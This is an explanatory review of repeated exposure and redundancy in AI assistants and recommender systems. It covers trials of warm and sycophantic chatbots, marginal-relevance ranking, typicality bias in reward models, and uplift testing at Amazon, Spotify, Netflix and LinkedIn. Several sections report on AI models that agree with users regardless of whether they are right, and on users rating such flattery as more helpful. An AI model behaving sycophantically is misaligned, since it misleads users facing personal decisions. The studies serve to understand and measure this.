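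The clearest sign that liking fades with repetition comes from *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). In this trial, 2,028 British adults talked to an AI model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activations to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to one that joked, claimed to have feelings and tried to build a relationship. After each conversation, people rated how engaging the model was from 0 to 100. The warm versions scored 11 points higher than the cold ones in the first session but only 4 points higher in the twentieth.

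Kirk and colleagues conclude that short-term preferences, like those developers use in training, overestimate how much people will approve of such behaviour in the long run. The effect of satiation is clear in direction but small. Ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points a session, or about three points over the month. Ratings of the cold versions rose by 0.19 points a session as people got to like them, which accounts for slightly more than half of the narrowing between the two. Helpfulness ratings were similar for warm and cold versions and stayed level.

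People can also enjoy something less without wanting it less. Sadness at the end of conversations grew over the month, and faster with the warm versions. Kirk and colleagues classed 23% of participants as wanting the model more while liking it less. A developer therefore can't assume that people who keep coming back still enjoy the conversations.

Warmth is different from agreement, since a warm assistant can still object to what a user says. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) varied agreement directly in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. They randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to a control group with no AI. Those with an assistant had 12 conversations over three weeks about personal matters, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, where simply agreeing could do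 harm.

Throughout, people found the sycophantic version more helpful than the other two and felt better after using it. They also felt more understood by it, and this feeling grew faster than with the neutral version. Other ratings, such as mood and certainty, stayed the same or fell slightly.

In Kirk and colleagues' trial, by contrast, the feeling of being understood declined for every version, and fastest for the warm ones. The results may differ because agreement has new content each time, while a jokey manner is much the same on day 20 as on day 1. For example, a person might hear on Monday that they were right about their sister and on Wednesday that they were right about their boss. Neither trial tested this explanation.

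Paying participants may also hide fatigue. Ibrahim and colleagues gave a bonus to people who completed all 12 sessions, whereas outside a study, people who tire of an assistant can stop using it. About 16% of those with an assistant didn't finish, and that share didn't differ significantly between groups. The researchers leave open whether the effects would grow or level off over months or years.

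*LLMs as Oracles* (2026) compares sycophantic, balanced and challenging assistants over three weeks, and reports on use rather than liking. People given the sycophantic assistant increasingly used it for subjective personal questions. The increases in the other two groups were not statistically significant, but neither were the differences between the three trends (p = 0.99), so this is weak evidence that agreement in particular makes people use an assistant more.

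Ratings may rise at first because people get used to an assistant. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to a chatbot about relationships on five consecutive days. Over that time, participants found it more competent and more useful, and felt closer to it, whether or not it had personal information about them. Their ratings of the appropriateness of its responses stayed level. The study varied personalisation, not agreement, but it suggests that growing familiarity could hide early satiation in short trials of agreement.

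*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* followed more than 2,000 adults for 12 months, long enough for novelty to wear off. But it examined how social use of chatbots relates to loneliness, not whether people kept liking it when chatbots agreed with them.

Even a clear fall in liking would not establish satiation, because people might instead have learned that the assistant praises everything and stopped taking its praise seriously. A trial could separate the two explanations by giving some users several weeks off, which none of the three trials of repeated conversations did. Satiation should wear off during the break, but users who had learned that the praise is automatic would probably still discount it afterwards.

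## Redundancy among items and among answers

Items are redundant when they overlap in a way that makes each worth less beside the others than alone. A second guidebook to Lisbon, for example, is worth little beside the first. This differs from a listener tiring of a song, which regains its value after a rest. A match score doesn't account for redundancy because the recommender scores each item as if it were the only one on the page.

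### Ranking documents by what they add

Search engines face the same problem. If a document's relevance to a query doesn't depend on the other documents, sorting by relevance gives the best page of results. Goffman (1964) argued in *On relevance as a measure* that relevance does depend on what the reader has already seen.

Carbonell and Goldstein (1998), in *The Use of MMR, Diversity-Based Reranking for Reordering Documents and Producing Summaries*, turned this idea into a ranking rule called maximal marginal relevance. The rule builds the list one document at a time, and at each step adds the document with the highest value of

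λ · (similarity to the query) − (1 − λ) · (highest similarity to any document already on the list)

The user can set λ anywhere from 0 to 1. At 1 the rule is ordinary ranking by relevance, and lower values penalise repetition more. Suppose a search for "visiting Lisbon" finds two guidebooks and a tram map, and λ is 0.5:

| Document | Similarity to query | Similarity to first guidebook | Score for second place |
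|---|---|---|---|
| First guidebook | 0.90 | – | Already first |
| Second guidebook | 0.85 | 0.95 | −0.05 |
| Tram map | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The tram map comes second, although it is the least relevant of the three. With λ above 0.75, the second guidebook would take its place.

If λ is too low, the rule favours documents unrelated to the query. If the example also included a tax form, with a similarity of 0.05 to the query and zero to the guidebook, then at a λ of 0.2 the form would score 0.01 and the tram map −0.04, so the rule would choose the form. The formula doesn't determine the right λ, because similarity is only a rough guide to whether one document makes another less useful. For example, someone deciding which guidebook to buy wants to see several, even though they are similar.

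Such rules are based on the idea that value is often submodular, meaning that an item never adds more to a collection than it would add to a part of that collection. For example, a guidebook worth £10 to someone who has none might be worth £2 to someone who already has one. Exceptions include a torch and its batteries, which are worth more together than apart.

### Why accurate lists repeat themselves

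Recommender researchers often treat accuracy and diversity as competing goals. Peng, Raghavan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Reconciling the Accuracy-Diversity Trade-off in Recommendations* that the two seem to conflict because accuracy metrics don't account for how few items a person can use. For example, someone choosing a film for this evening will watch only one, however many good ones are on the list.

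In their basic model, the user is in the mood for exactly one genre, which is genre t with probability p_t, and likes any given film in that genre with probability q. For a list of n films, n_t of them from genre t,

accuracy = (1/n) · Σ p_t · n_t · q

chance of at least one hit = 1 − Σ p_t · (1 − q)^(n_t)

where Σ means adding up over the genres. Accuracy is the expected share of the list that the user likes, while the chance of a hit is what matters to someone who will watch one film. Suppose there is room for two films, the user wants genre A with probability 0.6 and genre B with probability 0.4, and q is 0.7.

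| List | Expected hits | Chance of at least one hit |
|---|---|---|
| Two from A | 0.84 | 0.546 |
| One from each | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Two from B | 0.56 | 0.364 |

A list of the two A films has the most expected hits because the user often likes both, but the second hit is no use to someone who watches one film. When the user wants B, the list contains nothing they want to watch.

Choosing films by marginal value gives the right list, one A film and one B film. The first A film raises the chance of a hit by 0.42. A second A film adds only 0.126, because it helps only if the user wants A, dislikes the first film and likes the second (0.6 × 0.3 × 0.7). A B film adds 0.28 instead. The match scores stay at 0.42 for every A film and 0.28 for every B film, so a recommender that ranks by match chooses two A films.

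Peng and colleagues prove that in this model the most accurate list contains only the most likely genre, whatever the list's length. The list with the best chance of a hit approaches an equal split between genres as it gets longer, however strongly the user favors one genre. If the user wants comedy 80% of the time and action 20%, and q is 0.5, the best list of ten has six comedies and four action films, and the best list of 100 has 51 and 49. Each extra comedy halves the chance that the user wants comedy and has found nothing, so two extra comedies make up for comedy being four times as likely. But many recommenders show short lists, for which the best split can be far from equal. The best list of two is two comedies, which have a 60% chance of a hit, compared with 50% for one of each.

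The theorem also assumes that every film belongs to one genre, that each genre has an unlimited supply of equally promising films, and that the user either likes a film or doesn't. The best mix changes when these assumptions do:

- If people are harder to please in one genre, it needs more of the list. Peng and colleagues call this the "milk and ice cream theorem", after the way grocers give ice cream more space even though more customers want milk. If any one milk suits 90% of the people who want milk, and any one ice cream suits 30% of those who want ice cream, a long list should have more than six ice creams for every milk.
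- If the user can enjoy many of the items, variety matters less. In a simulation with tastes split 70 to 30 and a list of ten, the best list for someone who would use one or two items had six from the favourite genre. For someone who could use five, all ten came from it.
- If the quality of the films within each genre falls off very steeply, the most accurate list and the most useful one come out the same, and both are varied.

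How much the user's enjoyment varies from film to film matters too. In an earlier version of the paper with the same title, Peng, Raghavan and colleagues (2023) derive the best mix for several patterns of enjoyment. For a user who wants romance 70% of the time and action 30%, and who watches one film from a long list, their formulas give:

| Enjoyment of films in the wanted genre | Share of romance in the best list |
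|---|---|
| Either liked or not | 50% |
| Spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 60% |
| Better films steadily rarer (exponential) | 70% |
| A few films far better than the rest (Pareto, exponent 2) | 84% |

In the last case, another romance is well worth adding because it might be the rare film the user loves. The third row matches the proposal by Harald Steck of Netflix that a list should contain genres in the same proportions as the person watches them.

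A varied list helps when it covers things the user may well want, so the recommender still needs good predictions of taste. Variety alone can make a list worse. In the two-film example, if the second film is a documentary, which the user wants only 5% of the time, the chance of a hit is 0.455, lower than with two A films.

Peng and colleagues also tested the idea on records from Goodreads, a site where readers log books. For each of 206 readers, they compared the most accurate list with a varied list of the closest matches to each of ten books the reader had logged. The most accurate list had the better average match, and the varied list had the better best match, so the result doesn't depend on neat genres. But no reader saw either list, and the researchers measured a book's value by computing its match with the reader's other books.

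### Reward models score one answer at a time

The usual reward model has the same limitation, because its input is a prompt and a single answer. If an assistant gives the same coffee joke in five answers, each answer gets the score it would have got alone. The model can penalise repetition within an answer, such as a list that makes the same suggestion twice, but not between answers. Exceptions include the reward model in *You Only Judge Once* (2026), which takes several answers as input together, and *PEER* (2025), which reduces the reward for answers that resemble one another or the earlier conversation.

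Repetition between answers does no harm to a user who wants one joke and gets a good one, even if a thousand other people get the same joke. It matters when a user asks for another joke, when members of a team each ask the same assistant for ideas, or when software makes many attempts at a problem and keeps the best. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) notes that repeated attempts at a mathematical proof are useful only if they take different routes. These cases resemble choosing a film, since one good answer is enough and near-copies add little to the chance of getting it.

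### Raters' preference for typical text

Scoring answers separately allows repetition but doesn't explain why an assistant would settle on one joke when others are just as funny. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, attribute this largely to typicality bias, a tendency of raters to prefer familiar, predictable text. They write the reward as

r(x, y) = true usefulness + α · log P(y given x) + noise

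where P is the probability that a base model, one trained only to predict text, gives to the answer. Conventional answers have a higher P. If α is above zero, they earn more reward than unusual answers that are equally useful.

To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset with separate ratings for correctness and helpfulness. They found 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and tested whether the more typical answer got the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. In the fitted model, an answer one standard deviation more typical than its rival is rated more helpful about 59% of the time.

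This is good evidence that raters favour typical answers, but weaker evidence that they do so out of bias. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and if typical text is easier to follow, part of α reflects real usefulness. Zhang and colleagues also checked four other datasets, where the preferred answer was the more typical one in 52% to 62% of pairs, depending on the dataset and base model. They couldn't hold correctness fixed in these datasets, and in one of them GPT-4 made the judgements instead of people.

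Even a mild preference for typical text can have a large effect after training. RLHF pushes the assistant towards higher reward, while a penalty of strength β keeps it close to the base model. With the typicality term included, the ideal result of training gives each answer a probability proportional to

P^(1 + α/β) · exp(true usefulness / β)

When answers are equally useful, the second factor cancels out, and training simply raises the base model's probabilities to a power greater than one. Take four equally funny jokes, with invented figures:

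| Joke | Base model | After training, α/β = 1 | After training, α/β = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 53% | 79% |
| B | 30% | 30% | 19% |
| C | 20% | 13% | 2% |
| D | 10% | 3% | 0.1% |

The measured α doesn't show which column is closer to reality, because Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average probability per token (roughly, per word), while the formula uses the probability of the whole answer.

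Preference data is probably not the only cause, either. Zhang and colleagues measured the diversity of poems by Tulu 3 models at successive stages of training, on a scale where 100% is the maximum. Diversity fell from 45.4% in the base model to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, and to 10.8% after training on preferences. Most of the loss therefore came before the preference stage, although that stage nearly halved what remained. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), however, cites a study by Liu in which supervised fine-tuning preserved diversity and preference training reduced it. The training data may explain the disagreement. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compared 13 models from the Olmo 3 family on 15 tasks and found that the same training method had different effects on diversity depending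 on the data.

A user can recover some of the lost variety by asking for several answers at once. Zhang and colleagues propose also asking for the probability of each answer, for example by requesting five jokes with their probabilities. People rated pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar). Jokes requested one at a time averaged 1.83, jokes from a plain request for five averaged 2.93, and adding probabilities raised this only to 3.01. The probabilities helped more with poems, where the three averages were 1.90, 2.07 and 2.39. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that asking for probabilities did about as well as, or worse than, a plain request for all the answers. For jokes, most of the gain apparently comes from getting them in one reply, because the assistant writes each joke with the earlier ones in its context.

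### How similar the answers are

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) measured repetition within and between models. They took 100 open-ended requests based on real chatbot conversations and collected 50 answers to each from 25 models. They turned every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared the embeddings on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

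When a model answered the same request repeatedly, its answers had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen wrote identical mottos for a self-help page.

Jiang and colleagues also had 25 people rate each answer in a set, and compared the ratings with reward models' scores. The scores tracked the ratings less well among answers that people considered about equally good. Jiang and colleagues worry that training then favours one good answer over others that people like just as much. Some of the decline is unavoidable, though, because any correlation weakens when the ratings hardly vary.

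Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that the similarity figures exaggerate the repetition. Jiang and colleagues compared their figures with the similarity between answers to unrelated requests, which is only about 0.1. But two answers to the same request share a topic and usually a style, so they score high even when their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues reanalysed answers from 43 of the original models and found that pairs with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the repetition is real. The evidence for repetition across different models is weaker, because the bottom of their similarity range, 0.71, is about what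 pairs with different ideas score.

The best-known example from *Artificial Hivemind* is a request for a metaphor about time. The answers appeared to form two groups, rivers and weavers. When Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label the original answers, 90.2% used a river and only 3.3% used weaving, so the original description was wrong and the answers were, if anything, more repetitive than it implied. Human answers might be repetitive too, because people have compared time to a river since antiquity. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers for comparison, but suspected that chatbots had written most of what they received.

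*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) compares answers from 23 models with people's answers across 13 languages. The average similarity between people's answers was 0.657, and 245 of the 253 pairs of models scored higher. The other eight pairs all involved one of two very small models that produce garbled text outside English. There were only about 90 human answers per language, but the result is consistent with Wenger and Kenett's finding, described in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026), that models' answers to standard creativity tests resembled one another more than people's did, even after controlling for the structure of the answers. However, *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models vary too much on some datasets, so the pattern isn't universal.

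Changing the prompt can reduce the repetition, but it may make answers less relevant. Schaeffer and colleagues tried rewordings such as telling the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. Among the answers that a language model could classify, the most effective rewordings cut the share with the most common idea from 48% to about 35%. But the share of answers it couldn't classify rose from 20% to between 39% and 45%, and the number of distinct ideas didn't rise significantly. The researchers didn't test whether the new metaphors were good.

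Newer models may also be repeating themselves more while differing more from one another. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and Ding, 2026) compared 18 models on 25 measures of meaning, wording, structure and style. Across releases from 2024 to 2026, answers from the same model became more alike on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly, while answers from different models became less alike on 14 of 21. A user who wants a second idea may therefore do better to ask another model than to ask the same one again. The second model could still give the same idea in new wording, since the study also found that models tend to say similar things in different words.

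## Recommendations for things people would have found anyway

A recommendation adds little when it duplicates another item on the list or something the person already planned to do. Someone who checks a favourite band's page every Friday will hear the new album whether or not a music service suggests it. If the service does suggest it, its records will still show an accurate recommendation and a play.

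### The difference a recommendation makes

To put a number on a recommendation's incremental effect, also called uplift, imagine the same customer in the same week with and without the recommendation. Let Y(1) be 1 if the customer buys the item after seeing it recommended and 0 otherwise, and let Y(0) be the same for the week without the recommendation. The incremental effect is

E[Y(1) − Y(0)]

where E stands for the expected value. For purchases, this is the probability of buying with the recommendation minus the probability of buying without it. Take two invented items in an online grocery:

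| Item | Probability of purchase if shown | If not shown | Incremental effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customer's usual coffee | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.02 |
| An unfamiliar hot sauce | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.15 |

A recommender that ranks by probability of purchase chooses the coffee. If the shop shows each item to 100 such customers, it will record about 60 sales of coffee and 20 of hot sauce, but the recommendations will have caused only two of the coffee sales, compared with 15 of the hot sauce sales.

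Bodapati (2008) argued in *Recommendation Systems with Purchase Data* that firms should choose recommendations by how much each one raises the probability of purchase, rather than by the probability itself. Netflix later tried this incremental approach on its billboard, the large banner that promotes one title at the top of the homepage. Kawale and Chow, in *A Multi-Armed Bandit Framework for Recommendations at Netflix*, point out that members can easily find a popular title in another row or by searching, so the banner may do more for a lesser-known one. The incremental policy got fewer plays per showing than a policy that chose the title each member was most likely to play, as expected, because plays per showing include plays that would have happened anyway.

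Nobody can observe both Y(1) and Y(0) for the same person at the same time. *Online Evaluation Methods for the Causal Effect of Recommendations* (Sato, 2021) works out which experiments get around this problem. Suppose a shop assigns customers at random to one of two recommenders. Comparing each group's total purchases, including items the shop didn't recommend, is a fair test because the purchases people would have made anyway are about the same in both groups and cancel out. Comparing only purchases of recommended items favors the recommender that picks more things people were already going to buy.

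In one of Sato's simulations, customers bought 18.7% of the items that a standard recommender suggested, but the suggestions raised the probability of purchase by only 3.0 percentage points. With a recommender designed for uplift, customers bought 13.6% of the suggested items, and the suggestions raised the probability by 5.1 points. The data were partly synthetic because real data can't show what the same customer would do both with and without a suggestion.

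### Training a recommender for uplift

Sato, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Uplift-based Evaluation and Optimization of Recommenders*, sort items into four classes for each customer:

| | Would buy if not shown | Would not buy if not shown |
|---|---|---|
| **Would buy if shown** | False uplift | True uplift |
| **Would not buy if shown** | True drop | False drop |

A recommender should recommend items that customers would not buy otherwise. The usual accuracy measures can't distinguish these from items customers would have bought anyway, since the customer buys the item in both cases.

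Sato and colleagues use an old recommender's records to estimate how much true uplift a new one would produce. Suppose the new recommender picks ten items, and the old one showed five of them. If customers bought two of the five they saw and one of the five they didn't see, the estimated uplift is 2/5 − 1/5, or 1/5. This works if the old recommender chose among the ten as if at random. A real one wouldn't, so they also give a version that weights each outcome based on how likely the old recommender was to show the item.

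They change the training data too. An ordinary recommender treats every purchase as a positive example. Theirs counts a purchase as positive only if the shop had recommended the item, because a customer who bought something without a recommendation evidently didn't need one. Items that the shop didn't recommend and the customer didn't buy can also count as positive, because a recommendation might have sold some of them. Training treats only a fraction of these items as positive, because most probably wouldn't have sold either way.

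In tests on past records, these methods had the highest estimated uplift in most comparisons. The ordinary method tended to recommend popular items, while its uplift version tended to recommend impulse purchases such as pasta sauce and ready meals. Sato and colleagues left a comparison with live experiments for later work.

The impulse purchases show that uplift differs from marginal value. If a recommendation leads someone to buy a jar of sauce that sits in the cupboard for two years, its incremental effect is positive but the customer is slightly worse off. A link to the dishwasher tablets someone was about to search for doesn't change what they buy, but it saves them the search.

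### Amazon clicks that would have happened anyway

Outsiders usually can't run experiments on a shop's recommender, so Sharma, Hofman and Watts (2015), in *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data*, estimated the effect of Amazon's recommendations from browsing records. Their logs ran from September 2013 to May 2014 and covered 23.4 million visits to 1.38 million products by 2.1 million people who had installed Microsoft's Bing Toolbar and agreed to share their browsing history. A code in each Amazon web address showed whether the visitor had arrived from a recommendation, a search or somewhere else.

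About 30% of the visits came from recommendations, but the recommendations didn't necessarily cause all of them. Sharma and colleagues give the example of a shopper who looks at winter gloves and clicks on a recommended hat. Someone buying winter clothes might well have searched for a hat next. They call this a convenience click, because the recommendation only makes it easier to reach a page the shopper would have visited anyway.

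To separate convenience clicks from clicks that the recommendations caused, they proceeded as follows:

1. They looked for products with a sudden jump in visits, such as a book whose author has just been on television. Visits had to reach at least five times the product's usual level and five times the previous day's. They found 4,774 jumps, affecting 4,126 products.
2. They checked that interest in the products recommended on the same page had not jumped too, since a television appearance may also send people looking for the author's other books. They dropped a case if visits to a recommended product by other routes, such as search, had varied by more than 30% of the size of the jump. About 90% of the jumps passed.
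3. They divided the extra clicks on recommendations by the extra visits. If interest in the recommended products was steady, the extra clicks came from people who would not otherwise have visited those products. The result was a causal click rate of about 3%.
4. They applied this rate to visits in the week before the jump, and compared the answer with the number of clicks people had actually made.

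Suppose a book normally gets 100 visits a day, which lead to 12 clicks on recommendations. A television appearance brings 1,000 extra visits and 30 extra clicks, so recommendations cause clicks on about 3% of visits. On an ordinary day, that is about three clicks, and the other nine come from people who would have found the recommended items anyway.

The proportion was the same in the real data. Sharma and colleagues conclude that at least 75% of clicks on recommendations would probably have occurred without the recommendations.

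"About 75%" would be safer than "at least 75%", because the method has errors in both directions. It may overstate the effect of recommendations, since shoppers would search harder if Amazon removed them from the whole site. But requiring steady interest in the recommended products favours ones that few people want, which lowers the causal rate. The products with jumps were also more popular than average and included a disproportionate number of e-books, and their visitors had unusually strong interest in that type of product. The study covers page visits, not purchases, and only the "Customers who bought this also bought" lists, which Amazon did not tailor to the viewer.

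Sharma, Hofman and Watts (2016), in *Split-door criterion*, dealt with some of these problems by using the same logs without relying on sudden jumps. They looked for 15-day periods in which visits to a product and direct visits to a recommended product varied independently. This gave them more than 7,000 usable cases, spread across product categories in nearly the same proportions as the popular products in the logs. The causal click rate was 2.6%, compared with 9.6% from counting all clicks, so again nearly 75% of clicks would have happened anyway. That share ranged from 50% to 80% across categories.

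A randomised experiment on another shopping site supports the general size of the effect. If about 30% of Amazon's visits come through recommendations, and a quarter of those would not have happened otherwise, recommendations cause roughly 8% of all visits. Sharma and colleagues compare this with a 2012 experiment by Belluf and colleagues, in which 600,000 users of a Latin American shopping site were randomly assigned to see recommendations or not for a month. Recommendations raised page views per user by 5% to 9%.

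### Spotify's holdback test

The most direct way to learn what people do without a recommendation is for a company to withhold recommendations at random from a holdback group. Spotify already withheld a small share of its recommendations for routine experiments. In *Incremental Recommendation via Causal Models*, Vlontzos, O'Riordan and colleagues (2026) used the resulting data to decide which recommendations to leave out of the app's Home screen. Withholding an assistant's answers in the same way could show what those answers change.

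For each listener and item, Spotify's model estimates the probability p₁ that the listener plays the item after seeing it recommended, and the probability p₀ that they play it without the recommendation. Spotify measures the two over different periods, so subtracting p₀ from p₁ would not compare like with like. A play counts towards p₁ only if it comes within minutes or hours of the recommendation, whereas plays count towards p₀ over two days, because people take longer to find things by themselves.

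Suppose a listener who sees an album recommended has a 30% chance of playing it within an hour and a 45% chance of playing it within two days. Without the recommendation, the two-day chance is 35%. The recommendation raises the two-day chance by 10 points, but Spotify's two figures are the one-hour chance with the recommendation and the two-day chance without it. Subtracting them gives 30% − 35%, or −5 points. The two figures also come from somewhat different sets of cases, because Spotify's servers log about 30% more or fewer recommendations than the app displays.

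Vlontzos and colleagues therefore use two thresholds. Spotify shows the item only if

p₁ ≥ θ₁ and p₀ ≤ θ₀.

The first condition requires a good chance that the listener will play the item after seeing it. The second excludes listeners who will probably play it anyway. Together, the two conditions are a rough substitute for uplift. If θ₀ is 0.4, the rule rejects an item when a recommendation would raise the probability of a play from 0.5 to 0.9, but it can accept one when the probability would rise only from 0.18 to 0.20.

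They tested the rule on millions of users for two weeks, comparing it with the same model without the second threshold. With the rule, the model showed 7.1% fewer recommendations. Minutes spent on recommended content fell by 0.37%, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 0.86% to a rise of 0.21%, so the loss was not statistically significant. Measures of listener satisfaction didn't change significantly either.

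Whether this shows that the rule removed the right recommendations depends on how much of the listening recommendations cause. Suppose the removed recommendations were of average usefulness and the minutes include plays that would have happened anyway. If recommendations cause a quarter of those minutes, removing 7.1% of the recommendations should have reduced listening by about 1.8%, which the confidence interval rules out. If they cause only 5%, the expected fall is about 0.36%, almost exactly what Spotify measured. The result is evidence that the rule chose well only if recommendations cause more than about 12% of the minutes.

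### Whether 93% of recommendations were incremental

Vlontzos and colleagues infer from the 7% cut that about 93% of Spotify's recommendations were already incremental, meaning they went to people who would not have discovered the content otherwise. This doesn't follow, because the team chose the thresholds to meet targets for reducing the number of recommendations, subject to limits on lost listening. A stricter target might have removed 15% with no significant loss, and the same reasoning would then have put the incremental share at 85%.

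The test also didn't examine the remaining recommendations. The rule keeps items that listeners are unlikely to play on their own, but some listeners won't play them after a recommendation either. In Sato and colleagues' terms, the 93% mixes true uplift with false drop. Spotify could find out how much of it is true uplift by withholding some of the remaining recommendations at random and counting plays over the same two days in both groups.

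Even if Spotify's 93% figure were right, it would not contradict the estimate for Amazon, because it is a share of recommendations shown and the Amazon estimate is a share of clicks. People who already want something are much more likely to click on it. Suppose a service shows 1,000 recommendations, 70 of them to people who would have found the item anyway. If 42 of those 70 people click, and only 14 of the other 930 do, then 75% of the clicks come from people who would have found the item anyway, even though 93% of the recommendations go to people who would not have.

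The services also differ in how easily people can find things without recommendations. A shopper on a page about gloves is already looking for winter clothes and has a search box. Vlontzos and colleagues say that people who don't closely follow an artist or podcaster have few other reliable ways to discover the content featured on Spotify's Home screen. That would make a higher incremental share plausible at Spotify, though their test doesn't measure it.

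### Netflix and the next-best title

Companies also use holdback groups to measure improvements to a recommender. Spotify's *What is a Cumulative Holdback Evaluation?* describes a cumulative holdback evaluation as withholding from one group of users every change a company makes over a long period. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026) describes such a test at Netflix, where a control group kept the old recommender while most members received the new versions released in 2025. Because the control group still saw recommendations, the test measures what a year of improvements added, which may be much less than what recommendations add overall.

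Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, estimate how a worse recommender would affect viewing on Netflix. They fitted a model of viewing choices to 35 days of records from about two million American members. The model predicts that recommending random titles would reduce engagement, the chance that a member watches something on a given day, by 16%. Showing everyone the most popular titles would reduce it by 12%, and using a basic version of the kind of method Netflix had ten years earlier would reduce it by 4%.

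Members are more likely to watch a title that Netflix recommends to them than an average member is to watch it without a recommendation. The study attributes 51.3% of this gap to selection, because Netflix shows titles to people who were more likely to watch them anyway. It attributes another 6.8% to exposure, the effect of showing the title to an average member, and the remaining 41.9% to targeting, the extra effect on the members Netflix chooses.

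These figures are easier to follow with probabilities. If an average member has a 0.1% chance of watching a title without a recommendation, the following numbers roughly fit the study's results:

| | Not shown | Shown |
|---|---|---|
| Average member | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Member Netflix would choose | 1.6% | 3.0% |

The gap between 0.1% and 3.0% is 2.9 points. Selection accounts for 1.5 of them, the difference between an average member and the chosen one when neither sees the title. The recommendation adds 0.2 points for an average member and 1.4 for the chosen one, and targeting accounts for that 1.2-point difference.

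On these estimates, predicting taste well helps Netflix find both people whom a recommendation will influence and people who would have watched anyway. Targeting helped most with moderately popular titles. The most popular titles appeal to almost everyone, and the most obscure may be too hard to match with the right viewers.

However, the model's design partly determines this result. It assumes that recommending a title raises its appeal by the same amount for every member. In the model's formula, the same rise in appeal adds more to a 1.6% chance than to a 0.1% chance, so keener members will appear more responsive even if the data contain no direct evidence that they are. Zielnicki and colleagues checked the model against an experiment that changed how often Netflix showed different kinds of title, with about a million members in each of eight groups. The model predicted well which titles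 members would switch to (a correlation of 0.86), but this doesn't test how the effect of a recommendation varies between members.

When Netflix doesn't show a member one title, it shows another, so a title can have a large incremental effect and still be easy to replace. If a crime series would raise the chance that a member watches something by 5 percentage points, and the next-best series would raise it by 4, showing the crime series instead of the other adds only 1 point.

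Guo, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Raw Engagement*, describe how Netflix measures this. The recommender sometimes makes random choices and records how likely each choice was. From these records, the researchers estimate how much engagement Netflix would lose if it removed an item and the recommender substituted its next choice. They compared their estimates for rows of titles on the homepage with the losses measured in 11 experiments in which Netflix removed rows. The estimates explained about 82% of the variation in those losses (R² = 0.82), a strong result, although 11 experiments is a small number.

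### Withholding messages at LinkedIn

Companies pay for marketing messages even when the recipient would have bought anyway, so they have a direct reason to leave those people out. Wei, Bencina and colleagues (2026), in *From Prediction to Incrementality*, tested a system that chooses which LinkedIn members see which marketing campaigns in their feeds. The existing system favoured members with a high predicted chance of responding. The new one estimates each member's chance of buying with and without the campaign, then assigns campaigns to maximise the total difference within limits on spending and on messages per person. If no campaign is likely to raise a member's chance of buying, it sends that member nothing.

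Withholding messages made the two systems harder to compare fairly. In an early test, the new system delivered fewer messages than the old one, so comparing total sales put it at a disadvantage even if it had chosen better recipients. The researchers then required the new system to match the old one's spending and number of messages delivered.

The main experiment split members evenly between the two systems for eight weeks. The new system raised LinkedIn's measure of long-term value by 7.20% (p = 0.041), but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.31% to 14.09%, so the true gain could be very small. The new system differed from the old one in ranking by uplift, experimenting with uncertain choices, and coordinating campaigns under shared limits. Wei and colleagues say the result applies to the whole system, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from leaving out people who would have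 bought anyway.

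## When an answer that agrees with the user carries information

Telling users what they already believe often gives them information, unlike recommending an album that a listener was about to play, which changes nothing. A patient who is fairly sure that an ankle is sprained and not broken learns something when a doctor agrees, because the doctor could have disagreed.

The baker who blames old yeast for flat bread could get four kinds of reply, depending on whether the assistant agrees and whether it tells the baker anything:

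| | Tells the baker something | Tells the baker nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **Agrees** | It's the yeast, because live yeast would have raised the dough a little overnight even in a cold kitchen. | It's the yeast (from an assistant that accepts whatever cause people suggest). |
| **Disagrees** | It's the cold, because dough at 12°C can need most of a day to rise. | It might not be the yeast, since bread goes flat for many reasons. |

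Researchers more often sort answers by whether they are true. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) call agreement genuine if the user's claim is correct, and sycophantic if the claim is wrong and the model gives the right answer when nobody suggests one. If a user says that 18 − 12 is 5, and a model that would otherwise answer 6 agrees, the agreement is sycophantic. If the user says 6 and the model agrees, the agreement is genuine, but a user who was already certain of the answer learns nothing from it.

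A user can't tell genuine agreement from sycophantic agreement by reading the reply, because both repeat the claim. But the model's internal activations for the two diverge, from almost identical in the early layers (a cosine similarity of 0.99, where 1 is a perfect match) to nearly unrelated by layer 25 (0.07). These tests mostly used simple sums and facts.

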